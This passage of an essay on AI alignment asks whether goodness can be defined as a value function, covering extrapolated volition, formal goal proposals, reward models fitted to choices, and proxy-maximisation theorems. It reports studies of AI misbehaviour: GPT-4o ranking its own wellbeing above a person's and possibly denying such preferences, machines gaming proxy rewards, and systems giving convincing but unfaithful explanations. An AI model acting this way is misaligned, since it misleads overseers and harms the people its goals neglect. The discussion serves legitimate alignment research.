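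Arbital replies that the identity need not be obvious. You can sensibly ask whether 41 times 43 is 1,763, although it could not be anything else. Doing the multiplication removes that doubt. But if an infallible source told you that your extrapolated self ranks the fountain above the clinic, you might believe it and still wonder whether the fountain is better. This may be partly because nobody can run the extrapolation or follow its reasoning. Arbital also presents the theory as a way of rescuing ordinary moral talk, not as a report of what people consciously have in mind. When physicists found that heat is disordered motion, people kept the word "heat" and most of what they said about it. If the aim is a similar rescue, we should judge the theory by how much it preserves of what people say about better and worse.

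People say that they disagree with each other about what is good, and in the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a case that makes this hard for a definition of goodness to preserve. They adapted Hilary Putnam's story of a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which the inhabitants call "water", is not H₂O. Most readers think that the inhabitants' word refers to a different substance, so a visitor from Earth who says "Water is H₂O" is not contradicting them. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "good" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another, but their psychology is slightly different. Suppose that our moral judgements, fully worked out, depend on consequences, while theirs depend on duties. If moral words worked like "water", a visitor who said that Foot's driver should run over one person to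 save five would not be contradicting a local who said the opposite, even though they seem to disagree.

Extrapolated volition is open to this objection because it ties each person's words to that person's own mind. A defender could reply that views that look opposed today may converge after enough argument, and that both speakers would then have been referring to the same function all along. If the views never converge, the speakers may still have what the philosopher Charles Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude, as when one person wants to drive to the coast and another to the hills. Their beliefs don't contradict each other, but they can't both get their way. This explains why the visitor and the local would keep arguing, but not why at least one of them seems to be mistaken. Few people feel that a paperclip maximiser is mistaken in this way, so the theory is more convincing about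 minds very unlike ours than about minds nearly the same as ours.

### Advisers who know too much

In the mid-1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether a fully informed adviser was possible, and whether anyone should listen to one. Sobel argued that to compare lives fairly, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. But what some lives are like depends on not knowing about others. Someone who grew up in a closed religious community and never thought of leaving it experiences that life differently from someone who remembers a hundred alternatives. The adviser could live each life and forget it before starting the next, but would have to remember them all at once to compare them. Sobel added that the adviser might see our lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead. Railton's formula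 doesn't rule this out, because death could be what the adviser wants for the actual person.

Rosati questioned whether the wishes of somebody with so much knowledge and experience would have authority for me. That person would have a different character from mine, so I would need a reason to care what they wanted.

Yudkowsky gives an example in which an extrapolated self gets its authority from the person's own standards. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to grow out of it. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, and the actual Fred wants to become more like that version of himself. This is a good reason to trust short extrapolations. Over longer ones, a series of changes that each seem acceptable could still lead to someone whom Fred would not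 accept.

Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. You would agree with a nearby wish as soon as someone explained it, but you would find a distant one incomprehensible. He would let distant selves forbid things more easily than demand them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That might justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with cheesecake. This rule makes it safer to act on an adviser's wishes, but it helps less in explaining what "better" means, because a judgement that is hard to explain can be just as true.

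### The order of arguments

Extrapolating a person's values may give different results depending on which argument the person hears first. Suppose Fred gives a pain 10 points in a human but 3 in an animal, and accepts an argument only if its conclusion is within 2 points of his current view. One argument supports giving the animal's pain 5 points, and another supports 1. Fred will accept whichever argument he hears first and then reject the other, because its conclusion is now 4 points from his view.

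| Order | Fred's view at the start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for 5, then argument for 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Argument for 1, then argument for 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Hearing the arguments again would change nothing, because in both cases Fred ends up 4 points away from the argument he rejected. We could make the function definite by fixing the order of the arguments, but we would have to justify it. Averaging the two results gives 3, Fred's starting point.

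Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread", and wants a machine to leave options open where there is a lot of it. He accepts that Fred could develop in different ways and that the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs. A theory of meaning could similarly count x as better than y only if x ranks higher after every acceptable order of arguments. Whichever argument Fred hears first, he gives animal pain some weight, so an outcome with less of it is better if nothing else differs. Where human pain must be weighed against animal pain, perhaps neither outcome is better. The result would be a set of value functions and an incomplete ranking, like the one that represented the student's choice between his mother and the Free French.

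Disagreement between people raises the same problem on a larger scale. Arbital defines "right" separately for each person at each moment, and nobody knows how much people's extrapolated values would agree. The reader who commented on Arbital's entry expects differences to remain no matter how much people knew, and would settle for basic values that most people already share. We could count an outcome as better only if everyone's extrapolated values rank it higher, but then a single sadist could keep almost any outcome from counting as better than another.

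Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent. For example, your wish for a banana is muddled if you would reject one when given it but complain if you didn't get one. This weighing requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes, which was already a difficulty for Harsanyi's sum. If the rule for combining wishes is part of what "better" means, people who favour different rules may again mean different things by the word.

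### Evolved starting points

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has any justification for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. They hold that natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those attitudes matched any moral truth, so we have no reason to trust them. The philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce directed such arguments at moral values in general. Others have targeted particular values, such as retribution or the preference for our own species.

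Extrapolated volition seems to have a good answer to the worry that evolution has misled us about morality. Learning that a pill gave you your belief about where baobabs grow undermines that belief, because the pill has no connection with where the trees grow. But if our minds fix what "better" refers to, natural selection shaped both our judgements and the function they are about, so it is no coincidence if the two roughly match. Street drew a similar lesson and adopted a view on which moral truth depends on our attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette, where we don't worry that evolution has misled us because our attitudes settle what etiquette is.

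Dale and Saad doubt that this makes attitude-dependent views safe from debunking. The claim that moral truth depends on our attitudes is not itself supposed to depend on them, so evolution might have misled us about it. Debunking can also happen during the extrapolation. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give it up on reflection because of certain facts about evolution. On this theory, those facts are evidence that the belief is false.

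A defender can accept the example about food, since extrapolation is supposed to correct beliefs in light of new facts. The more serious danger is that people would reject every value once they understood its origin, leaving no way to rank outcomes. But rejecting a value requires some standard, and that standard would have an evolutionary history too. Dale and Saad themselves consider arguments against all values at once the least plausible kind, because rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than overhauling most of what we believe. The theory's main support is how people use moral words and respond to cases like the murder pill. Evolution probably shaped those responses, but they are still evidence of what people mean.

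### Writing the function down

E is undefined until someone specifies what the extrapolation does. AI researchers have made several attempts, usually to give a powerful machine a goal.

Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition in words in 2004, and it still has no mathematical definition. Under the proposal, an AI would extrapolate how people would develop together, not separately, and act where their wishes agree. This assumes the AI can model minds and predict how they would change. Yudkowsky calls the step from a person's brain to their volition "something complicated", and describes spread, muddle and distance as ad hoc quantities that a better theory would probably replace. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely". Later proposals replace his terms instead of making them precise.

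*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to define a goal exactly. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would identify it. As the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, Christiano's proposal is to take a mathematical model of one person's brain, place it in an imaginary environment where it can reflect for centuries, and adopt whatever utility function it chooses. In the online discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explained that the imaginary person would have unlimited computing power and could begin by creating pleasant surroundings and some colleagues.

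The proposal assumes that such a person would reason well. Participants in the discussion worried that the person might go mad, become absorbed in pleasure or drift away from their original values, and that early choices about the environment would shape everything that followed. Christiano acknowledged that anyone who woke up with infinitely powerful computers would realise that their situation was hypothetical, which might change how much they cared about hypothetical people. He didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to disaster.

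The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) is a formal definition of a goal for a machine, published by Leake and Persson in 2023 at Orthogonal, a research organisation, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. The definition starts with a computer file that contains a question. It then specifies the answer the computer's user would have produced, after some interval, if the file had contained a different question, such as how to score a machine's possible actions. The definition treats the answer as a formula, evaluates it, and uses the resulting scores as the machine's goal.

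Most of the mathematics is needed to locate the file. Leake and Persson consider a range of possible computable universes and look for programs that could extract the file from a universe's state and replace it with another of the same length. They give less weight to complicated or slow programs. They also assume that someone can build an AI that only searches for a high-scoring answer to a mathematical problem. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake imagines this AI producing a single action and then halting.

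The 2023 version contained most of the details Leake and Persson considered critical, but they were still unsure how to combine scores from different possible locations of the file. Even a perfect version would not define goodness. Orthogonal accepts that QACI would maximise diamonds if the person answering the questions wanted that.

### From a brain to a ranking

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is closest to the theory of extrapolated volition, because Ku presents it as an account of what we should do as well as a goal for machines. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult brain in it. Ku's definition, written as a computer program, has four main steps.

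A brain is a physical system, so to find a person's decision algorithm, the program first has to identify their beliefs and desires from brain states. We can say that a pocket calculator adds because its electrical states can be translated into numbers in a way that fits addition. Translating the starting state and adding always gives the same answer as letting the circuit run and translating its final state. Ku looks for a similar translation from brain states to beliefs, desires and decisions. Many translations might fit, so the program favours one that compresses the brain's behaviour well, explains as much of it as possible, and makes the person's beliefs coherent and their choices rational. Ku therefore starts from the brain's whole causal structure, not just the person's choices.

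People have desires about what to do, but also standards for what to value and how to decide. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) describes idealising a person's values by simulating every way the person might develop. Each possible future self gets more weight if its decisions satisfy the person's higher standards, if its values have not changed for unrelated reasons such as noise or bias, and if that development is likely. Suppose we multiply these three factors, using invented numbers, for the mayor, who wants the fountain but would prefer not to act out of vanity.

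| Possible development | Meets own standards | Free of distortion | Likelihood | Weight | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects and becomes less vain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | Clinic |
| Carries on as before | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.120 | Fountain |
| Has a head injury | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | Library |

Carrying on as before is the most likely development, but the clinic gets about twice as much weight as the fountain because the less vain self is better by the mayor's own standards.

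The mayor and other people each have values that involve their own concepts. Before comparing those values, the program replaces each concept with what it refers to in the world.

Finally, a social welfare function combines everyone's idealised values into one ranking, which Ku compares to finding their centre of gravity. The original version used only the order in which people ranked outcomes. A reader asked how it would rank a middling outcome against an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that the utility functions would have to cover gambles as well as outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do.

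In the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart*, a participant suggested that people's moral views may depend less on their fundamental norms than on the contests for status around them. Ku replied that this is a bigger problem for Christiano's proposal, which simulates the whole person, biases included, whereas MetaEthical.AI follows only the reasoning that the person's own standards support. This works if those standards can be separated from the biases. But if someone judges an argument by whether their own group accepts it, the bias is already part of their standards.

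Ku described the program as an initial prototype. About 42 per cent of its procedures had automated tests in 2019, mostly the simpler ones, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is difficult to test on an ordinary one.

### Defined but out of reach

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's proposal to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody will ever count the primes below it one by one, but n is still definite. The same could be true of v. The theory that goodness is the output of a function doesn't require anyone to be able to compute that output.

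Some definitions can't be computed exactly, even with unlimited time. Ku's program measures how well a translation compresses a brain's behaviour using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. No program can calculate this length for every string. Suppose a program a million bits long could. By adding a few lines, we could make it search for a string that no program shorter than two million bits can produce, and print the first one it found. But the enlarged program would be shorter than two million bits, so it could not produce that string. Ku would replace the measure with an approximation, and believes that everything else in the program is computable, though the time needed might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

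An AI might not have to run the computation, because it could make good guesses about the result. Leake gives the example of asking whether a boy in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. An exact answer might require computing the history of the universe up to that moment, but people can guess sensibly, and an AI could ask them. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal objected that the definition alone may not support such guesses. Christiano's definition includes data from brain scans. Suppose we replaced the data with a cryptographic hash (a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original) and an instruction to find the data by searching every possibility. The definition would still pick out the same function, but an AI with only the definition could not even work out that torture is bad. QACI would therefore give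 the AI a lot of other information, including a copy of Wikipedia.

Good information doesn't guarantee good guesses about long extrapolations. Mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below an enormous number because they have a theorem about how primes thin out, and they can check its estimates against exact counts for smaller numbers. We have no comparable theorem about how people's values change. We can check a guess about what someone will think after a week of reading and argument, but nobody has observed the result of a thousand years of reflection.

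## Can the function be recovered from people's choices?

Developers of language models usually work from what people choose now, not from what they would want after long reflection. The developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and this model can then score answers that nobody has compared. They train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the method also worked for whole outcomes, researchers could recover a value function from ordinary choices, without defining goodness or simulating a brain.

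### Fitting scores to choices

The standard way to fit the function is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option x a score r(x) and assumes that

P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

Here P(x over y) is the probability that someone chooses x over y, and exp(r) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. The odds of choosing x are exp(r(x) − r(y)) to 1, so equal scores mean even odds, and if x scores 1.1 higher, the odds are about 3 to 1. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the odds depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same number to every score changes no prediction.

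Suppose 120 residents compare the town's projects two at a time. Ninety choose the clinic over the flood wall, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the clinic scores 1.1 higher. Eighty choose the wall over the library, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the wall scores 0.7 higher. If the library scores 0, the wall scores 0.7 and the clinic 1.8. The model can now predict how residents would choose between the clinic and the library, a comparison that wasn't in the data. The odds multiply, so the clinic should win by 6 to 1, or about 103 residents to 17.

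But suppose only 72 residents choose the clinic over the library. No scores fit all three results, so the program calculates the scores that make the residents' choices most probable, which are about 0.86 for the clinic, 0.26 for the wall and 0 for the library.

| Comparison | Residents choosing the first | Number the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic or wall | 90 | 78 |
| Wall or library | 80 | 68 |
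| Clinic or library | 72 | 84 |

The fitted scores give the correct total for each project (the clinic wins 162 choices in both columns) but are off by 12 choices in every comparison. The method is the same for language models, except that a neural network calculates the score from the question and the answer, and the program adjusts the network instead of a separate score for each answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model:

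- Preferences are transitive.
- A single number for each option determines them.
- The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two numbers.
- Choices are independent across pairs, and it makes no difference who is choosing.

A group can violate the first assumption even if none of its members does. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three options form a circle, as they do in Ann, Bob and Cara's rankings, and each option beats the next with a probability of 2/3. The Bradley–Terry model fits this best by giving all three options the same score, which predicts even odds for every pair. One alternative is to learn the probabilities without any scores, then look for a mixture of answers that no other answer would beat more than half the time. The machine can then choose its answers from that mixture, but this method gives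 up on finding a value function.

Pairwise choices can also hide what people disagree about. Suppose half the residents of one town rank the clinic first, the wall second and the library third, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second town, half rank the wall first, the clinic second and the library third, and the rest reverse that. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both towns, but the natural compromise is the wall in the first town and the clinic in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot in general identify the different types of chooser, and that researchers need rankings of three or more options to do so.

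Even when the model fits, its scores measure how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much better it is. Everyone would take $101 over $100, so the data would push the gap between their scores towards infinity. If we asked the five kindergarten children to choose, four would pick an extra toy each over the fifth child's cure, and the model would score the toys higher by about 1.4. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not for choosing between gambles, where the sizes of the gaps matter.

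The data may not record preferences at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes choices that express a stable preference from those that express a weak one, perhaps formed during the task, and those that express none. Someone who has no view, or who finds two answers incomparable, still has to pick one, and that choice looks the same in the data as one that expresses a stable preference.

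### The same choices, opposite goals

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that people are more likely to choose what they value more. If they instead tend to choose what they value less, scores of −0.86 for the clinic, −0.26 for the wall and 0 for the library fit the residents' choices exactly as well as the original scores did, and the library becomes the best project.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any hypothesis about their goal. They describe a person as a goal, R, combined with a planner, p, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair such that p(R) = π. Even if the observer can already predict everything the person will do, every possible goal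 fits that behaviour when combined with some planner, because a planner can ignore the goal and produce π regardless.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Ku, measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest pair is the one that takes the shortest program to describe. Here are four explanations of everything the mayor does.

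| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| A famous fountain and a healthy town | Fairly sensible, with some biases |
| The exact opposite | Does whatever the first planner would do for the opposite of its goal |
| None | Does whatever the mayor in fact does |
| Doing whatever the mayor in fact does | Always takes the most rewarding next step |

The first two pairs are about equally simple, because adding two minus signs to the program turns one into the other. The last two are close to the simplest possible. The mayor's behaviour can be worked out from any pair that produces it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and the last two are only slightly longer than that description.

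Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than these two, but they give good reasons. The sensible explanation has to specify every bias exactly. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language. A contrived language could have a one-letter name for the sensible pair, but choosing it for that reason would require already knowing which pair is sensible.

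Asking the mayor doesn't help, because the answer is also behaviour. A planner that makes the mayor act against their own wants could also make them lie about those wants. Brain scans would give the observer more than behaviour, but Ku's program, which starts from the brain, favours interpretations that make the person's choices rational, and that assumption about people doesn't come from the scan.

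*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which assuming rationality gives the wrong answer. Children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and they know that they will get the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and so get two. A program that assumed they were choosing rationally would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. A more plausible explanation is that they wanted more and couldn't stop themselves from pointing.

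The parent is surely right, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that people rely on shared assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong when working out each other's goals, not that those goals are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and think that a few of them, combined with enough data, might be enough to infer a person's goals. But someone has to choose the assumptions, and people's judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and sometimes change in response to argument.

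### From what people want to what is good

David Hume observed that no set of purely factual premises implies a conclusion about what ought to be. Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of this gap between "is" and "ought". But there is one gap between what people choose and what they want, and another between what they want and what is good. What the three-year-olds want is a fact about them, though their pointing does not settle it. Whether getting five treats would be good for them is a further question, which even a perfect account of their wants would not answer. Similarly, Broome's farmers all want the outcome without the flood works, although that outcome is worse.

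*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies Hume's point to the data developers collect. Someone who chooses answer A over answer B may be expressing an ethical commitment, following a whim, trying to conform, misreading the answers, or trying to influence how the machine behaves later. The record is the same in each case. Given some assumptions about people, more records might show which explanation is more likely, but not which motives ought to count.

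An added premise can close the second gap. For example, if an outcome is better whenever people would prefer it after full reflection, then facts about people imply facts about which outcomes are better. That premise has to come from something other than the facts about people, such as the theory of extrapolated volition. Assuming that the residents' scores measure how good the projects are would also close the gap, but that assumption is much less plausible.

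In November 2025, John Wentworth argued in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that what people value differs from what they call good. On his account, we find out what we value by imagining things and noticing which ones feel "yummy" and make us long for them, but we learn about goodness from messages we get from parents, teachers, religious leaders and films. Some of these messages, such as not to steal, help people trust one another. Others seem designed to make children easier to manage. A gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality is still attracted to men, and the messages mostly make him ashamed. Wentworth advises people to put their values first, but carefully, because someone who ignores all the messages may end up friendless, broke or in prison.

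One reader objected that he counts helping sick friends among his values, although the thought of delivering their groceries merely annoys him. Another pointed out that people absorb messages so thoroughly that the messages become desires, as when a twelve-year-old longs for the clothes that older girls wear. Wentworth accepted that these desires are then her own. A third asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has only heard from others that it is wrong. Wentworth answered that the sadist has practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends, but that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do a lot of it.

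The distinction is useful, but Wentworth's "goodness" is as much a matter of fact as his "values", since it consists of messages that people spread. If everyone in a society enjoyed tormenting animals and praised it, someone could still ask whether the animals' pain made things worse. A value function is supposed to capture that sense of "worse", and surveying people's feelings or messages would not answer the question. The choices that developers collect probably reflect both "values" and "goodness", because people sometimes pick the answer they enjoy and sometimes the one they think they should approve of.

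### Maximising an incomplete function

A function fitted to choices will also leave things out. Whether the omissions matter depends on how hard a machine maximises the function. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which a person wants more of, and limited resources that force trade-offs between them. A machine maximises a proxy, a function that counts only some of the attributes.

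Suppose the town's clinic has two attributes, speed and quality of care, and patients' utility is the sum of the two. Reaching level s in either one costs 2ˢ, so each extra point costs twice as much as the last. The clinic's total budget is 16. A machine whose proxy counts only speed takes over when speed is 1.

| Speed | Quality | Cost of speed | Cost of quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
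| 1 | 3.8 | 2 | 14 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3.8 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 3.997 | −5 | 15.97 | 0.03 | −1 |
| 3.9999 | −10 | 15.999 | 0.001 | −6 |

At first the machine raises utility, because the clinic was too slow and can speed up with little loss of quality. Utility peaks when both levels are 3. After that, the machine gives up more and more quality for tiny gains in speed, because its proxy rewards even those gains and leaves out quality. If quality can fall without limit, utility can too.

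Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens under two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. This means roughly that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state impossible or puts its utility below that level. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then, for every proxy that omits an attribute and every level of utility, however low, a machine that fully maximises the proxy ends up at or below that level. They also prove that the guarantee fails without compactness.

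The result in the example depends on both conditions. If quality could not go below 0, utility would end at about 3.9, which is worse than at the start but not catastrophic. If speed and quality always traded one for one, with their sum limited to 10, the machine could lower quality forever and utility would stay at 10. How much the theorem should worry us therefore depends on whether the things a real proxy omits can get very bad and whether the losses grow faster than the gains. In a clinic, for example, cutting waits by a few hours does not make up for treatment that kills people.

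The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes. People could make the machine hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, but they would have to identify those attributes or find a way to limit the machine's effects in general. They could also update the proxy. Someone who checked on the clinic regularly could let the machine raise speed to 3 and then stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine can keep improving things if people keep switching its proxy to whatever they currently care about most, as long as it wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

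*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy can fail even when it omits nothing. The proxy in the paper gives a small reward for something that is useful only as a means. Suppose a machine gets 100 points for opening a clinic, then must wait 99 days before it can start on another. It also gets 5 points for each day that it holds money raised for a clinic. Opening clinics earns about 1 point a day on average, while holding the money earns 5, so the machine never opens a clinic. This is a natural mistake, because people do value money for a clinic, and someone rating the machine's progress might well give some credit for it.

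*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that count every attribute people care about, and shows that some of these proxies are still highest at the state people rank lowest. These results are mathematical, so they show what can go wrong with a reward model but not how often it does. Still, they undermine the hope that a powerful maximiser given a nearly correct function will reach a nearly optimal outcome.

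### Utility functions in language models

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and asked repeatedly to estimate the probability of each choice.

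They used a model devised by the psychologist Louis Thurstone instead of the Bradley–Terry model. In Thurstone's model, the utility of an outcome varies around an average from one occasion to the next, and the size of that variation can differ between outcomes. The fitted averages serve as the utility function.

The fit improved as the models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples showed circular preferences. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, and the researchers could predict utilities more accurately from the models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

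*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes that a single ranking plus random noise explains such choices. It tests a stronger condition than the absence of circles. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The residents' choices contain no circle but violate this condition, because 75 per cent chose the clinic over the wall and only 60 per cent chose it over the library. Language models also violated it, even after the researchers controlled for the order of the options, their labels and the instructions.

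This is good evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. It is weaker evidence against the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because choices based on a single ranking can violate the condition if the utilities of some outcomes have a much larger spread than others. For example, three outcomes could have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The first would then beat the second almost every time but the third only 54 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues' design has a different weakness. It forces the model to answer "A" or "B", so it cannot show whether two outcomes are incomparable for the model.

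Even if the critics are wrong and some language model's choices fit a utility function perfectly, that would not show that the function ranks outcomes correctly. A second model that always made the opposite choice would fit the negative of that function equally well, and at most one of the two rankings could be correct. Coherence excludes circular preferences, but it does not exclude bad ones, such as those of a paperclip maximiser.

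Preferences can be orderly enough to yield exchange rates between outcomes and still be ones few people would accept. Mazeika and colleagues found that the model GPT-4o treated one life in Japan as equal to roughly ten in the United States. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They remark that the model's answers may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat the fitted functions as something to correct, and tried replacing one with the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

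### Can a fixed function survive a changing world?

Spizzirri argues that any fixed specification of values, whether a reward model, a utility function or a written constitution, will eventually fail. One reason is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Another is Berlin's view that values have no common measure, which Spizzirri takes to mean that no consistent utility function can represent them completely. That inference is too quick, because Chang distinguishes incommensurable options, which lack a common measure, from incomparable ones, which can't be compared at all. The third and most distinctive reason is that a capable machine changes the world it acts in, and so changes what the words in its specification mean.

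Suppose developers train a machine to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later the machine learns to give clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. Transparency could now mean giving clear explanations or giving accurate ones, and the specification doesn't distinguish them because nobody had needed to. Consent can become ambiguous in a similar way. A machine that asks permission before acting may gain so much trust that people agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri thinks that regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, and that a machine is safe in the long run only if it can keep revising its concepts through contact with people.

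A value function over *all* outcomes would not fail in this way. Each outcome includes its circumstances, so a future with honest explanations and a future with convincing false ones are separate outcomes with their own values, even if no one has thought of the difference. Sotala gives the example of American law, which used to hold that a landowner controlled everything above the land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". People had written this rule for a world without flight. Aeroplanes made it absurd, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld a decision by Congress to treat the airways as public. A function over all outcomes would already have ranked a world in which aeroplanes cross farmland against one in which every farmer can forbid them.

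Spizzirri's examples are therefore evidence against functions that people write down or fit to today's choices. Such functions cover the situations people have met and extend to others by guesswork. The examples don't rule out a fixed function for betterness. Spizzirri doesn't claim to prove that no fixed approach could work, and recommends fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor.

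The argument would apply more widely if what makes one outcome better than another could itself change. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) points out that societies revise their priorities, for example by putting sustainability ahead of other goals as awareness of the environment grows. If people do this because they have learned what pollution does, the function need not change, since it already gave weight to the people whom pollution harms. If they come to care about forests for their own sake, they may have discovered something that was true all along or adopted a new standard, and only a new standard would require a new function. We could keep a single function by making the date an input, but we would then have to decide which date's standard to use when comparing a future in which people keep their present values with one in which they lose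 them.

A machine can also pursue a fixed goal while revising its beliefs about what the goal requires. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The goal stays the same as the machine learns more about the person who wrote the description, but its beliefs about the goal change. Spizzirri objects to similar proposals because the machine assumes that people have a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. The objection is fair if betterness is incomplete, though the envelope could contain a set of functions. Somebody also has to choose the machine's assumptions about how evidence bears on the contents of the envelope, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

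Spizzirri's alternative also needs a standard for judging values, because a machine that keeps revising its values might improve them, or people might manipulate it into worse ones. Spizzirri lists resistance to manipulation among the things such a machine must have. For Spizzirri, the standard is the continuing human practice of moral argument, and no moral truths beyond it are needed. But the machine takes part in that practice and can change it. In the case of consent, people trust the machine and approve of what it does. If enough of them do so for long enough, what it does may come to count as good by the standards of the practice itself. We can call that a failure only if we can say that the outcome is worse even though the people in it no longer think so.

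## Would an intelligent agent pursue what the true function ranks highest?

Suppose that a true value function, v, exists. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on a machine to act on v just because it is intelligent enough to work v out. If we could, people would not need to specify v themselves, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would find it and bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

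### Possible, buildable or likely

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve any goal, including calculating digits of pi forever or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The only highly intelligent beings we know are human, which may be why such goals seem odd for an intelligent being. But human minds vary little compared with the range of minds that could exist. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose minds seem very different, had nearly identical brains by that standard.

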